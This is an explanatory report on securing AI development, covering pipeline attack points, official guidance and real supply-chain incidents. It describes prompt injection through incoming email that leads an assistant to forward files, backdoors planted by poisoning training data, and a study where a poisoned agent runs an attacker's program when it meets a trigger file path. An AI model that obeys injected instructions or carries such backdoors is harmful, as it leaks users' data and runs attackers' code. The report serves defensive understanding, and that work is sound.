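# Cybersecurity of AI Development: Software Security Practices and Public-Private Cooperation

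## How an AI system is built and what can be attacked

The cybersecurity of AI development means protecting AI systems, and the places where people build them, from theft, tampering and disruption. Part of any AI system is ordinary software, which people write, others can read, and a vendor can correct line by line. The central part is a model, a very large set of numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts by processing large amounts of data. Nobody writes these numbers by hand, and nobody can reliably tell from looking at them what the model will do. Software engineers have spent decades learning how to check code, sign it, list its parts and repair its flaws. How well those practices work on a trained model depends on how the model is made and who handles it along the way.

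### The AI pipeline

The AI pipeline is the chain of steps and tools that turns data and code into a running AI system. For a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), the chain starts with a great deal of text. A catalogue of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget (NIST, 2025). Developers scrape text on this scale from the web, and no staff could read it all, so whoever controls some of the pages controls a little of the training data. Planting material on those pages to change what the model learns is called data poisoning.

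Much of the training code comes from outside the developer, including numerical libraries, data loaders, and tools for splitting the work across machines. Each of these is a dependency, meaning outside software that a program needs to run, and most have dependencies of their own. The people who put all this together are often data scientists, who on average know much less about security than conventional software developers, according to *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), a guide to machine-learning pipelines from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

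The training program runs on a computing cluster that the developer owns or rents, with hundreds or thousands of processors in a data centre, a fast network and shared storage. A run can last for weeks, and machines fail in that time, so the program saves its progress at intervals in checkpoints, each containing the model's weights at that moment. The cluster's storage therefore accumulates copies of the weights, which a thief would want.

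Training usually happens in stages, which NIST illustrates with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token in a huge quantity of raw, low-quality internet text. It then trained on a small set of ideal answers written by people. After that, people compared alternative answers, a second model learned to predict which ones they preferred, and further training pushed the first model towards answers that the second scored highly. People can check the datasets from the later stages by hand, but not the pre-training data.

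Before release, developers evaluate the finished weights by running standard benchmarks and having testers simulate attacks, a practice called red teaming. These tests leave most possible inputs untried. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, warn of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a rare trigger sets off. Checking that the file has not changed since release will not reveal a backdoor that was there from the start, and scanning the file without running the model will not reliably find one either.

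A developer can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, or publish them. A model with published weights is called open-weight, and people mostly get it from a model hub, a public site for downloading models and datasets. Hugging Face is the best known. The download often includes code as well as weights. Tan and colleagues point out that it can contain small programs for loading or converting the model, and that some file formats allow code to run as soon as someone loads the file. For this reason, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British and US cyber agencies (NCSC and CISA) issued with partners in 2023, advises developers to treat imported weights as untrusted third-party code by scanning them and opening them only in isolation.

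Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of their own examples. Many do this by training an adapter, a small extra file of weights that works together with the original ones. The model is then deployed on servers, behind an interface that people or other programs use to send it inputs. The last step, now common, is to connect the model to tools. A program around the model collects text from outside sources and passes it to the model, scans the output for requests such as a database lookup, carries them out, and adds the results to the next input. A system that works through this loop is called an agent.

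OpenSSF draws the pipeline as a loop of nine stages, from planning to monitoring, in which new data sends the model back for retraining. It also maps ten well-known threats, from a list by the security non-profit OWASP, to the stages where they arise. Supply-chain attacks, which come in through something the developer obtained from outside, appear at eight of the nine stages. Model theft appears only at planning and at serving, the stage where the model answers users, which seems too narrow. A thief who gets into the cluster can steal the model before it is deployed, and NCSC and CISA ask for access controls on models in research and development too.

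### The running example: an email assistant

In generative AI, NIST observes, different organisations often carry out the different steps. Take a company that wants an assistant for its staff. It downloads an open-weight model from a hub and fine-tunes it on its own documents: contracts, manuals, old support tickets. It then deploys the result as an assistant that reads employees' email and calls internal tools, so that it can look up a customer's record, open a ticket or send a reply. An attacker could enter at any of these points:

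| Point of entry | Who controls it | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training data | The model's developer, and the owner of every website it scrapes | Plant text that changes what the model learns |
| 2. Training code | The developer, and the outside programmers who maintain its dependencies | Slip hostile code into a package that the developer installs |
| 3. Computing cluster | The developer or its cloud provider | Log in with stolen credentials and interfere with the training run |
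| 4. Stored weights | The developer | Alter the weights before anyone publishes them |
| 5. Evaluation | The developer | Falsify results, or hide a behaviour that the tests will not trigger |
| 6. Model hub | The hub, and whoever holds the publisher's account | Replace the files, or upload a lookalike that runs code on loading |
| 7. Fine-tuning | The company, and anyone whose writing is in its documents | Get poisoned text into the documents, or supply a doctored adapter |
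| 8. Deployment | The company and its cloud provider | Copy the fine-tuned model, swap it for another, or overload it |
| 9. Incoming email | Anyone who knows an employee's address | Send text that the assistant follows as if it were an instruction |
| 10. Internal tools | The company and the tools' suppliers | Use the assistant's permissions to read records or send messages |

By the time the company has the model file on its own machines, the first six points have already passed. It can scan the file and perhaps confirm who published it, but it can't inspect 11 trillion tokens or check who had a login to the cluster. NCSC and CISA accept that users of AI components, including firms that build them into their own products, usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. They want the component's provider to take responsibility for security further down the supply chain. That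 rule is reasonable between a vendor and a paying customer, but it is weaker for a free download, where the publisher may have no obligation to the company and may not be identifiable.

Fine-tuning data can also be attacked, even though the documents belong to the company. Customers wrote many of those support tickets, so a patient attacker can become a customer and plant text in the data by submitting tickets.

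Incoming email is the easiest route for an attacker because it requires no stolen password or server access. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to process through the same channel. The harm depends largely on which tools the model can use. An assistant that can only summarise messages will produce a misleading summary, but one that can send mail and open customer records can leak those records.

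Using an open-weight model also makes it easier for attackers to learn about the system. Security researchers grade attackers by what they know about the target. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and look at the outputs, and NIST uses "gray-box" for the range in between. Anyone can download the model that the company started from and practise on it in private, so an attacker who works out which model it was is already well into the gray-box range. The fine-tuned version will differ somewhat, but it is doubtful that this gives much protection, because researchers have built misleading inputs on one classifier and used them successfully against another, a method NIST calls transferability.

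### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists describe what an attacker can damage in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* gives the standard definitions.

Confidentiality means keeping information from people who are not authorized to see it. It is breached if an outsider gets the email assistant to reproduce a contract from its fine-tuning documents. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to call this property "privacy", and use the word for secrets about the model as well as for personal data.

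Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction, and being able to show that it is authentic. For example, someone could replace the assistant's weights with an altered set that reports every invoice from one supplier as already approved. No data would leak and the assistant would answer everything else normally, so the damage would be hard to notice.

Availability is timely and reliable access, and an attacker can damage it without crashing anything. NIST lists energy-latency attacks, which use up a model's time and computing power. They require only the ability to send the model inputs. A few thousand emails written to keep the assistant busy for as long as possible would delay the staff and leave the company with a large bill.

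For generative AI, NIST adds another attacker goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the model's output. An employee who persuades an AI assistant to write malware has not obviously damaged the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, but most owners would still consider this a security failure.

### Vulnerability, exploit, patch, supply chain

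A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets someone break its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Definitions vary, and NIST's online glossary lists more than a dozen from the agency's own publications and other government documents. One is close to the definition above, while another covers only an error, flaw or mistake in computer software. These two definitions cover much the same weaknesses in a web browser, but they may differ for the email assistant, because its code may contain no error even when it obeys an instruction hidden in a message.

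The IEEE explainer *Exploit* defines an exploit as code, data or a sequence of commands that takes advantage of a vulnerability to cause unintended behaviour. Exploits for ordinary software take skill to write, but one for an AI assistant might be a paragraph of plain English.

NIST defines patching roughly as changing installed software to correct a security or functional problem, or to add a capability. An older definition in the NIST glossary calls a patch a "repair job", an immediate solution that is not necessarily the best one. In November 2026, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, described a string of outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies that resulted from patches for flaws found by AI. Models are harder to patch because their weights have no faulty line to replace.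 The developer has to train the model further or put filters around it, and either may change how the system behaves elsewhere. NCSC and CISA therefore advise developers to treat major updates to data, models or prompts like new versions of the product.

NIST's *supply chain* glossary entry defines the term as the linked set of resources and processes that runs through several tiers of developers, from sourcing a product to delivering it. The software supply chain is all the outside code, files and services that go into a product. AI systems have all these dependencies, and NIST identifies several new kinds: data collection and scoring, third-party models, and plugins that connect a model to other services.

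### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and failures without an attacker

A company that uses an AI assistant for email could have its payroll file leak to a stranger in at least three ways. In an attack on the AI system, the stranger sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and forwards the file. In an attack carried out with AI, the stranger uses their own AI model to find a flaw in the company's mail server and takes the file from there, without involving the assistant. The file could also leak by accident, if an employee asks the assistant to send it to a colleague and the assistant picks the wrong address.

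News coverage often confuses attacks that use AI with attacks on AI systems. When the White House responded in the spring of 2026 to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks, it was concerned about what people might do with the model. How well Anthropic could protect Mythos from theft is a separate question, although someone who stole such a model could use it for cyberattacks. An attacker could also use one model to write emails that mislead another.

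NIST excludes accidental failures, such as inaccuracy, from its catalogue of attacks. This distinction is harder to apply during an incident, since the log will show, for example, a payroll file going to a stranger in either case. NCSC and CISA ask operators to watch for both intrusions and natural drift in data, which can change a system's behaviour without an attack. The remedies differ because an accident calls for better testing and tighter permissions, while an attacker will study those changes and try again.

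There are two kinds of attacks on AI systems. Some exploit the way models learn from data, and NIST catalogues these. Others are ordinary break-ins, such as using a stolen administrator password to get into a training cluster. NIST leaves those to older classifications. A company defending the email assistant has to deal with both, since attackers will use whichever is easier.

### The government agencies

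Much of the guidance on these problems comes from a few government bodies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) works to protect US federal systems and critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Its resources are shrinking, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and oversees the security of the US government's military and classified networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops standards, tests and technical guidance. Following the guidance in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems is voluntary.

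The National Cyber Director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity and coordinates national cyber policy across federal departments, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reports that Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced Sean Cairncross in an acting capacity in November 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes guidance for businesses, public bodies and individuals, and helps them respond to successful attacks.

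## Secure development guidelines and the assumptions behind them

Most official advice on building secure AI systems is general software security advice with additions. Much of it rests on the idea of "secure by design". *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024) uses the term in the narrow sense, meaning that developers address a product's security requirements and risks while they are still designing it.

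CISA broadened the meaning of "secure by design" in a campaign it launched in 2023. According to Help Net Security's *How Secure by Design helps developers build secure software* (2026), the agency urges vendors to put their customers' security first and to reduce exploitable flaws at the source. NCSC and CISA want vendors to take ownership of their customers' security, be radically transparent, and organise themselves to make security a top business priority. Much of this would shift security work from customers to vendors.

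A product is "secure by default" if it is reasonably safe before anyone configures it, which matters because most users never change the settings. In a guide described by Help Net Security, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and SAFECode, a software industry forum, suggest as a rule of thumb that a feature 80% of users don't need should start switched off. NCSC and CISA would ideally have products offer only the most secure option.

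Every product needs some security added after release, in the form of patches, filters and warnings, but NCSC and CISA argue that building security in early prevents costly redesigns later. They also admit that this approach takes significant resources throughout a product's life.

A secure design for the email assistant would prevent the model from sending a message outside the company without an employee's approval. A secure default would leave the sending tool off until an administrator turned it on. If the company let the model send messages without approval and installed a filter for suspicious ones after a leak, it would be adding security after release. The filter has to recognise each bad message, while the approval step requires an employee to review every external message, although a hurried employee may approve them without checking.

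### NIST's framework and its AI profile

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is NIST's set of practices for producing software with fewer vulnerabilities. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) explains that few models of the software development process cover security in detail, so NIST wrote practices that developers can add to any of them. The framework also gives buyers and suppliers a common vocabulary.

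Version 1.1, which NIST lists as final, dates from February 2022. The 2025 document is a draft of its successor, which adds one practice on continuous improvement and another on reliable updates. NIST planned to finish the new version by the end of March 2026.

In July 2024 NIST published a profile of the framework for generative AI, SP 800-218A, which is the document by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues. A profile adapts a general framework to a particular use. This one is for companies that produce models, companies that build systems on them, and organisations that acquire those systems. The company with the email assistant belongs to the second group, and partly to the first because it fine-tunes. The framework has four groups of practices:

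| Group | Work for any software developer | Main additions for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization | Set security requirements, assign roles, train staff, secure the development environment | Include data scientists; continuously monitor the systems that hold models, weights and training data |
| Protect Software | Restrict access to code, let buyers verify a release, archive each release | Protect weights and training data as well as code, and store them separately |
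| Produce Well-Secured Software | Model threats, review and test code, choose safe default settings | Check data before training on it; test the model again after retraining |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities | Find flaws, fix them and trace their causes | Allow for the cost of rebuilding a model; decide in advance when to stop using it or return to an older one |

The largest addition is a new practice for data. Booth and colleagues want developers to analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, track where it came from, record which parts have no known origin, and include adversarial samples (inputs like those an attacker might craft) in training and testing. The company can do most of this for its support tickets. It knows which system the tickets came from, but outsiders wrote them, so a good record of their origin won't show whether the text is hostile.

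Booth and colleagues recommend protecting weights in proportion to the risk, with measures such as encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, and computers with no network connection. They also recommend that people and programs have only indirect access to weights, and that developers consider barring all human access. The company needs to protect both the open-weight model it downloaded and its fine-tuned version from tampering. Only the fine-tuned version needs to be kept secret, because the original is already public and the fine-tuned version may reproduce parts of the company's contracts.

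The profile does not cover the deployment and operation of AI systems, so it gives the company little help once the assistant is running. Booth and colleagues also acknowledge that developers can apply the usual version control to a model's source code, but that the weights exist only after training, and it is hard to track everything that went into it. They advise developers to introduce secure practices as far as possible during training and to document what those practices do not cover.

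### The 2023 Guidelines, stage by stage

The *Guidelines for secure AI system development* also cover deployment and operation. Claire W presented them for the NCSC in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* on 27 November 2023, a few weeks after Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-one other agencies joined the NCSC and CISA in publishing them, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors. They are mainly for providers who build on a hosted model or access one through an external interface, so the email assistant is close to the intended case.

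At the design stage, NCSC and CISA want the developer to be confident that the task needs AI, which sorting support tickets by department might not. If the task does need AI, the company has to choose between training a model, adapting an existing one and paying for access to someone else's, and it should first examine any outside provider's security. It should also consider what would happen to staff, customers and the wider public if the assistant behaved unexpectedly or an attacker took control of it. The most useful advice for this system is probably to restrict the actions a model can trigger and to make users opt in to riskier capabilities. For example, the company might let the assistant look up one customer's record but not export the whole database.

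During development, the company should hold model suppliers to the same standards as its other software suppliers, and have an alternative ready for any critical system. If a model that is free to download doesn't meet those standards, the company can in practice only pick a different one. NCSC and CISA also want developers to keep track of their models, data, prompts and logs, and to be able to restore a good version after an attack. Logs are easy to overlook, but the assistant's logs would contain employees' email, so a thief who copied them could read it without breaking into the mailboxes.

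Another concern at this stage is technical debt, which means shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. NCSC and CISA expect AI projects to have a lot of it because these projects move quickly and lack well-established protocols. For example, the company might give the assistant an administrator's password to get a demonstration working and never replace it.

Deployment covers the servers, the release and the plan for incidents. Attackers may be able to reconstruct a model's abilities or its training data by sending it queries, so the company needs controls on the query interface as well as on the weight files. It should release the assistant only after security tests, which here would include emails with hidden instructions. NCSC and CISA also want offline backups of critical material and staff trained for AI incidents. They want vendors to give customers good audit logs at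 no extra charge; without logs, the company might never learn which email caused a leak.

Once the assistant is in use, the company should monitor its outputs for sudden or gradual changes and log its inputs, within the limits of privacy law. Logging is awkward for an email assistant because nearly every input is somebody's correspondence. NCSC and CISA also want providers to let security researchers look for vulnerabilities and report them.

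The advice on updates has aged less well. NCSC and CISA call for automated updates by default in every product. In its draft of SSDF version 1.2, NIST prefers to let customers control updates and wants suppliers to test them to reduce disruption. A vendor can do both by turning automatic updates on and letting customers delay them. For the email assistant, the delay would give the company time to test a new model itself before staff depend on it.

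### What followed the Guidelines

The Guidelines are now three years old, and Europe and the United States have since taken work on secure AI development further in different ways. The UK government produced a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security. ETSI, a European standards organisation, then based a standard on both the Guidelines and the code, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

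ETSI began with a technical specification in April 2025. ETSI (2025) describes 13 core principles, which expand into 72 "trackable principles" across five phases of a system's life. In December 2025, after a vote by national standards organisations, ETSI turned the specification into a full European Standard, EN 304 223. ETSI presents it as the first globally applicable standard for AI cybersecurity. It covers deep neural networks, including generative AI. Estonia's standards catalogue lists ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) as valid from 31 December 2025 and links it to no EU directive or regulation. Anyone can download the standard for free.

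The first of NIST's two current projects is a set of control overlays. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls for information systems, with the details filled in for a particular situation. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls and guidance, so they should be more specific than the SSDF profile. NIST plans five, for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. In the overlay for developers, NIST (2025) proposes to link the catalogue to the practices in SP 800-218A.

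Progress has been slow. NIST hoped to issue a public draft of the first overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The agency updated its page for the *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* on 20 October 2026, and the newest document there is an annotated outline from January for predictive AI. The email assistant would instead come under the overlays for generative assistants and single agents.

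The project's name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new official material, though the definition still covers the same technologies. Older documents keep their titles, so readers looking for NIST's work have to search for both terms.

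NIST's second project is the Cyber AI Profile, now called the Cyber SI Profile. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which organisations use to manage cyber risk, to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI (Betancourt, 2026, *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*). The profile is voluntary for most organisations and offers considerations instead of fixed requirements. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held three working sessions on it in April and May 2026. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

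The list of attacks keeps growing. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft of its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, this time focused on agents, and invited comments until 18 December.

### Whether developers follow the guidance

There is little evidence on how many developers do what these documents recommend. *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who have left CISA, want to build on the secure-by-design campaign they led there. They helped the campaign win pledges of safer products from hundreds of firms. The pledges show that companies are willing to sign, but not how many changed their products or whether any of the changes concerned AI.

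Compliance would be hard to measure because much of the guidance is too general to check. NCSC and CISA want developers to release a model only after "appropriate and effective" security evaluation. A company could say it had done this whether it ran one benchmark in an afternoon or paid for a month of red teaming. Booth and colleagues recommend scanning all models for backdoors under the organisation's own policies, which leaves each company to set its own test. Other items are easy to check, such as whether a vendor charges extra for audit logs.

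NIST wrote its profile this way on purpose. Booth and colleagues call it a starting point, "not a checklist", because some practices won't suit some uses and each organisation has to weigh risk, cost and feasibility. That is reasonable for a document that has to serve both a leading AI laboratory and a company with one email assistant, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier followed the practices. For that, Booth and colleagues suggest a contract that sets out who is responsible for each task and how they will attest to having done it. They also say NIST may add examples of how to carry out each task, since the profile mostly describes what to do.

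Others are trying to make the guidance easier to check. In July 2026 CIS and SAFECode (2026) updated their guide to assessing software security. The guide matches the SSDF's practices with evidence a developer can show an assessor, and the new version covers AI in more detail. ETSI's trackable principles may help in a similar way. An assessor can use such evidence to confirm that a developer scanned a model, but this does not establish that the scan could have found anything.

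### The case for treating AI as software

All this guidance rests on the argument that software security applies to AI systems because they are software. Much of this argument is clearly right. A training cluster has administrator accounts, weights are files on a disk, and the link between the email assistant and the customer database is an ordinary program. Attackers can target all of these with familiar methods, and familiar defences work. Booth and colleagues therefore hold that AI systems inherit much of the risk of any other digital system.

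NCSC and CISA advise developers to fit AI work into their existing secure development practices, partly for practical reasons. Companies already have security teams, scanning tools and procedures for software. A separate set of rules for AI would take years to build and might leave gaps between AI and software security.

NIST takes this reasoning far in its AI profile, where 42 of the 48 tasks come from the ordinary framework, three of them reworded. The other six are new, and five of those concern training data or weights. Booth and colleagues added nothing about AI to ten of the old tasks, including the one on choosing secure default settings.

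They do note that AI blurs the boundary between code and data, and that building models is still more of an art than an exact science. The case for software security is therefore weaker for the model than for the programs around it. To apply the same practices to the model, a developer has to rely on four assumptions, all of which are reasonable for ordinary software:

1. Developers can list a product's components and inspect them. Programmers who use an outside package normally name it in a file, often with its version number, so a tool can collect the names into a bill of materials. The source code is text, which people and scanning programs can read for known kinds of mistake. Even if a vendor supplies only the finished program, specialists can often work out what its parts do.

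2. Someone else can repeat a build and check the result. A build turns source code into a program that a computer can run, and the tools that do this follow fixed rules. With the same code, tools and settings, they can produce an identical file, although developers may first have to remove details such as the time of the build. If an outsider repeats the build and gets a different file, there is reason to suspect tampering.

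3. A flaw has a location, and a developer can fix it without disturbing the rest. Programmers divide their code into small parts with defined jobs. If one part misjudges the size of an email attachment, the repair may take a single line, and the developer can run the same tests before and after to see whether anything else has changed. Ordinary software doesn't always behave so well, as the outages that followed patches for AI-found flaws in 2026 showed. But engineers can usually identify the change that caused the trouble and withdraw it.

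4. A program can keep instructions apart from data. Programmers write the instructions in advance, and the program handles whatever a user types as material to work on. Sometimes they mix the two by mistake, for instance by pasting text from a web form into a database command, which lets an attacker type a command into the form. The standard remedy is to send the command and the text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Programmers still forget to do this, but where they do it correctly, that form of attack no longer works.

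## How compromised components enter an AI system

The company building the email assistant uses four kinds of outside components: software packages, model files, training data, and the tools it connects to the assistant. Developers can inspect some of these far more thoroughly than others.

### Software packages

Most AI developers write in Python and install other people's code with a program called pip. By default, pip fetches packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish, and also fetches whatever those packages depend on. An attacker can exploit this by getting pip to install a different package from the one the developer intended, or by taking over the intended package itself.

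The nightly test versions of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept on their own index. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. PyTorch explained on 31 December that the installer pip gave PyPI precedence, so people who used pip to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package. It contained a program that copied login keys, system information and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory to an outside server.

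The damage was limited because the stable releases were unaffected and the program ran only if someone's code loaded the triton package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default. According to the security company Wiz (2022), the uploader said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. Security specialists call this kind of attack dependency confusion. PyTorch's developers switched to a dependency with a new name and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

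In November 2026 an attacker took over the official agent-framework package on PyPI and, on 17 November, uploaded two new versions containing hostile code. The package installs Microsoft's Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, which the company with the email assistant might well use to connect the model to its ticket system. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that Python ran the hostile code every time it started, even if no program used the framework. The framework itself behaved normally because both versions still relied on Microsoft's genuine core package.

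The code searched for passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services, code repositories and Hugging Face. It also requested new access tokens from cloud services, though the security company StepSecurity found no confirmation that any were issued. Someone who steals a publisher's Hugging Face key may be able to replace that publisher's models, so a compromised package can lead to a compromised model file.

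PyPI quarantined the first malicious version after 31 minutes. The attacker uploaded a second two minutes later, and it stayed available for about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month, but few people can have installed a malicious version in that time. TechRadar uses the package's average download rate to estimate about 150 downloads. Applying the same rate to both periods gives a figure closer to 190.

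In Microsoft's account, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) writes that the malicious code was in the published packages and never in the source repository. Reviewing the repository would therefore not have revealed it. Microsoft still took the repository offline as a precaution, and on 25 November it had no date for restoring it. None of the security companies' reports explains how the attacker got the right to publish. *For the 2nd time in weeks, Microsoft packages laced with credential stealer* recounts that StepSecurity had documented an earlier compromise of another official Microsoft package, durabletask, in mid-May of the same year.

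The standard defence is to pin versions, which means naming the exact version of each package so that pip does not install the newest. Taylor advises users to pin version 1.26.0, the last clean one. Those who installed a later version should treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential it could reach and rebuild it from scratch. Pinning conflicts with NCSC and CISA's advice to make automatic updates the default, and automatic updates were one way the stealer could reach a machine.

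Companies can partly resolve this by installing packages only from an internal copy of approved versions, as Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends in Help Net Security's report. A company that waited a day before adding new versions to that copy would have avoided both malicious releases, because PyPI removed them within the hour. The wait would also delay urgent security fixes, so someone has to be able to waive it. To limit the damage when a malicious package gets through, Paulsen also suggests deleting the build environment after each job, using credentials that expire within an hour, and blocking outgoing connections to any address not on an approved list.

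### Model files

Developers save a trained model's weights to disk, and many have used pickle, Python's own method for saving objects. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the saved object, and the program that loads the file carries them out. Those steps can call other functions on the computer, so whoever prepared the file can run code on the machine of anyone who opens it. Loading such a model is therefore as risky as installing software, even though it looks like opening a document.

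Safer formats such as safetensors store the numbers with a description of how they are arranged, and contain no instructions to run. Tan and colleagues want publishers to state which format they use, so that a company can refuse pickle automatically. For older formats, scanners examine a file without loading it and flag instructions that call suspicious functions. Tan and colleagues describe one tool, MalHug, that also extracts the scripts from a model's repository and analyses what they would do.

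In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May, the AI security company HiddenLayer found an imitation on Hugging Face under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, but added instructions to download the repository and run a script.

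The script first printed fake training output to look like a normal loading program. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets and took screenshots. The command failed on Linux and Mac computers.

The attack did not require an unsafe weights format, so a company that accepted only safetensors files could still have been compromised. A scanner that read the script could have detected that it ran commands from an outside site, but not the malware itself, which was never in the repository. The attacker could change the malware at any time without changing the files on Hugging Face.

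The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. HiddenLayer gives no count of actual victims. It also found six more repositories with nearly the same script. Another account had uploaded them on 24 April under names borrowed from well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

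Hugging Face removed the imitation after HiddenLayer reported it. A company choosing a model should start from the developer's own website and follow its link to the hub, since download counts and likes are easy to fake. It should first open the files in isolation, as NCSC and CISA advise, on a machine with no stored passwords. A signature can help confirm who published a model if the company knows whose signature to expect.

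### Training data

Anyone can try to poison a model's training data by publishing text on the web, but the size of the data used to seem like some protection. Researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. A suitable training set for a model with 13 billion weights is 260 billion tokens, and even 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Repeated runs and some variations in the amount of clean text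 brought the total to 72 models.

The poisoned documents were meant to create a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the input. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of 50 as a working attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

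Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, which is closer to the situation of the company with the email assistant. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. A company therefore can't rely on a large archive of legitimate support tickets to offset a few malicious ones.

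The backdoor in this study produced gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour that the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without training the models further. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to find a way to get them in.

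*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in a training set. The researchers worked with stored copies of real pages and posted nothing on live sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived filtering for language and quality. Multiplying these rates suggests that a planted comment would reach the training set from about 0.13% of pages.

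At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Most of those attempts would take very little effort, because most pages don't accept comments. But the comparison with the 250-document result makes the attack look easier than it is, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the earlier study averaged 1,680 tokens. The estimate also depends on a single filtering system, and large AI companies may use stricter ones.

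Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the highest dose, their largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to under three. The larger models lost more of the bias than the smaller ones.

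Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on data that was 0.1% poison, then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer, using only clean data. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice when a trigger appeared. The most successful trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. In tests with such paths, the largest agent issued the hostile command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent.

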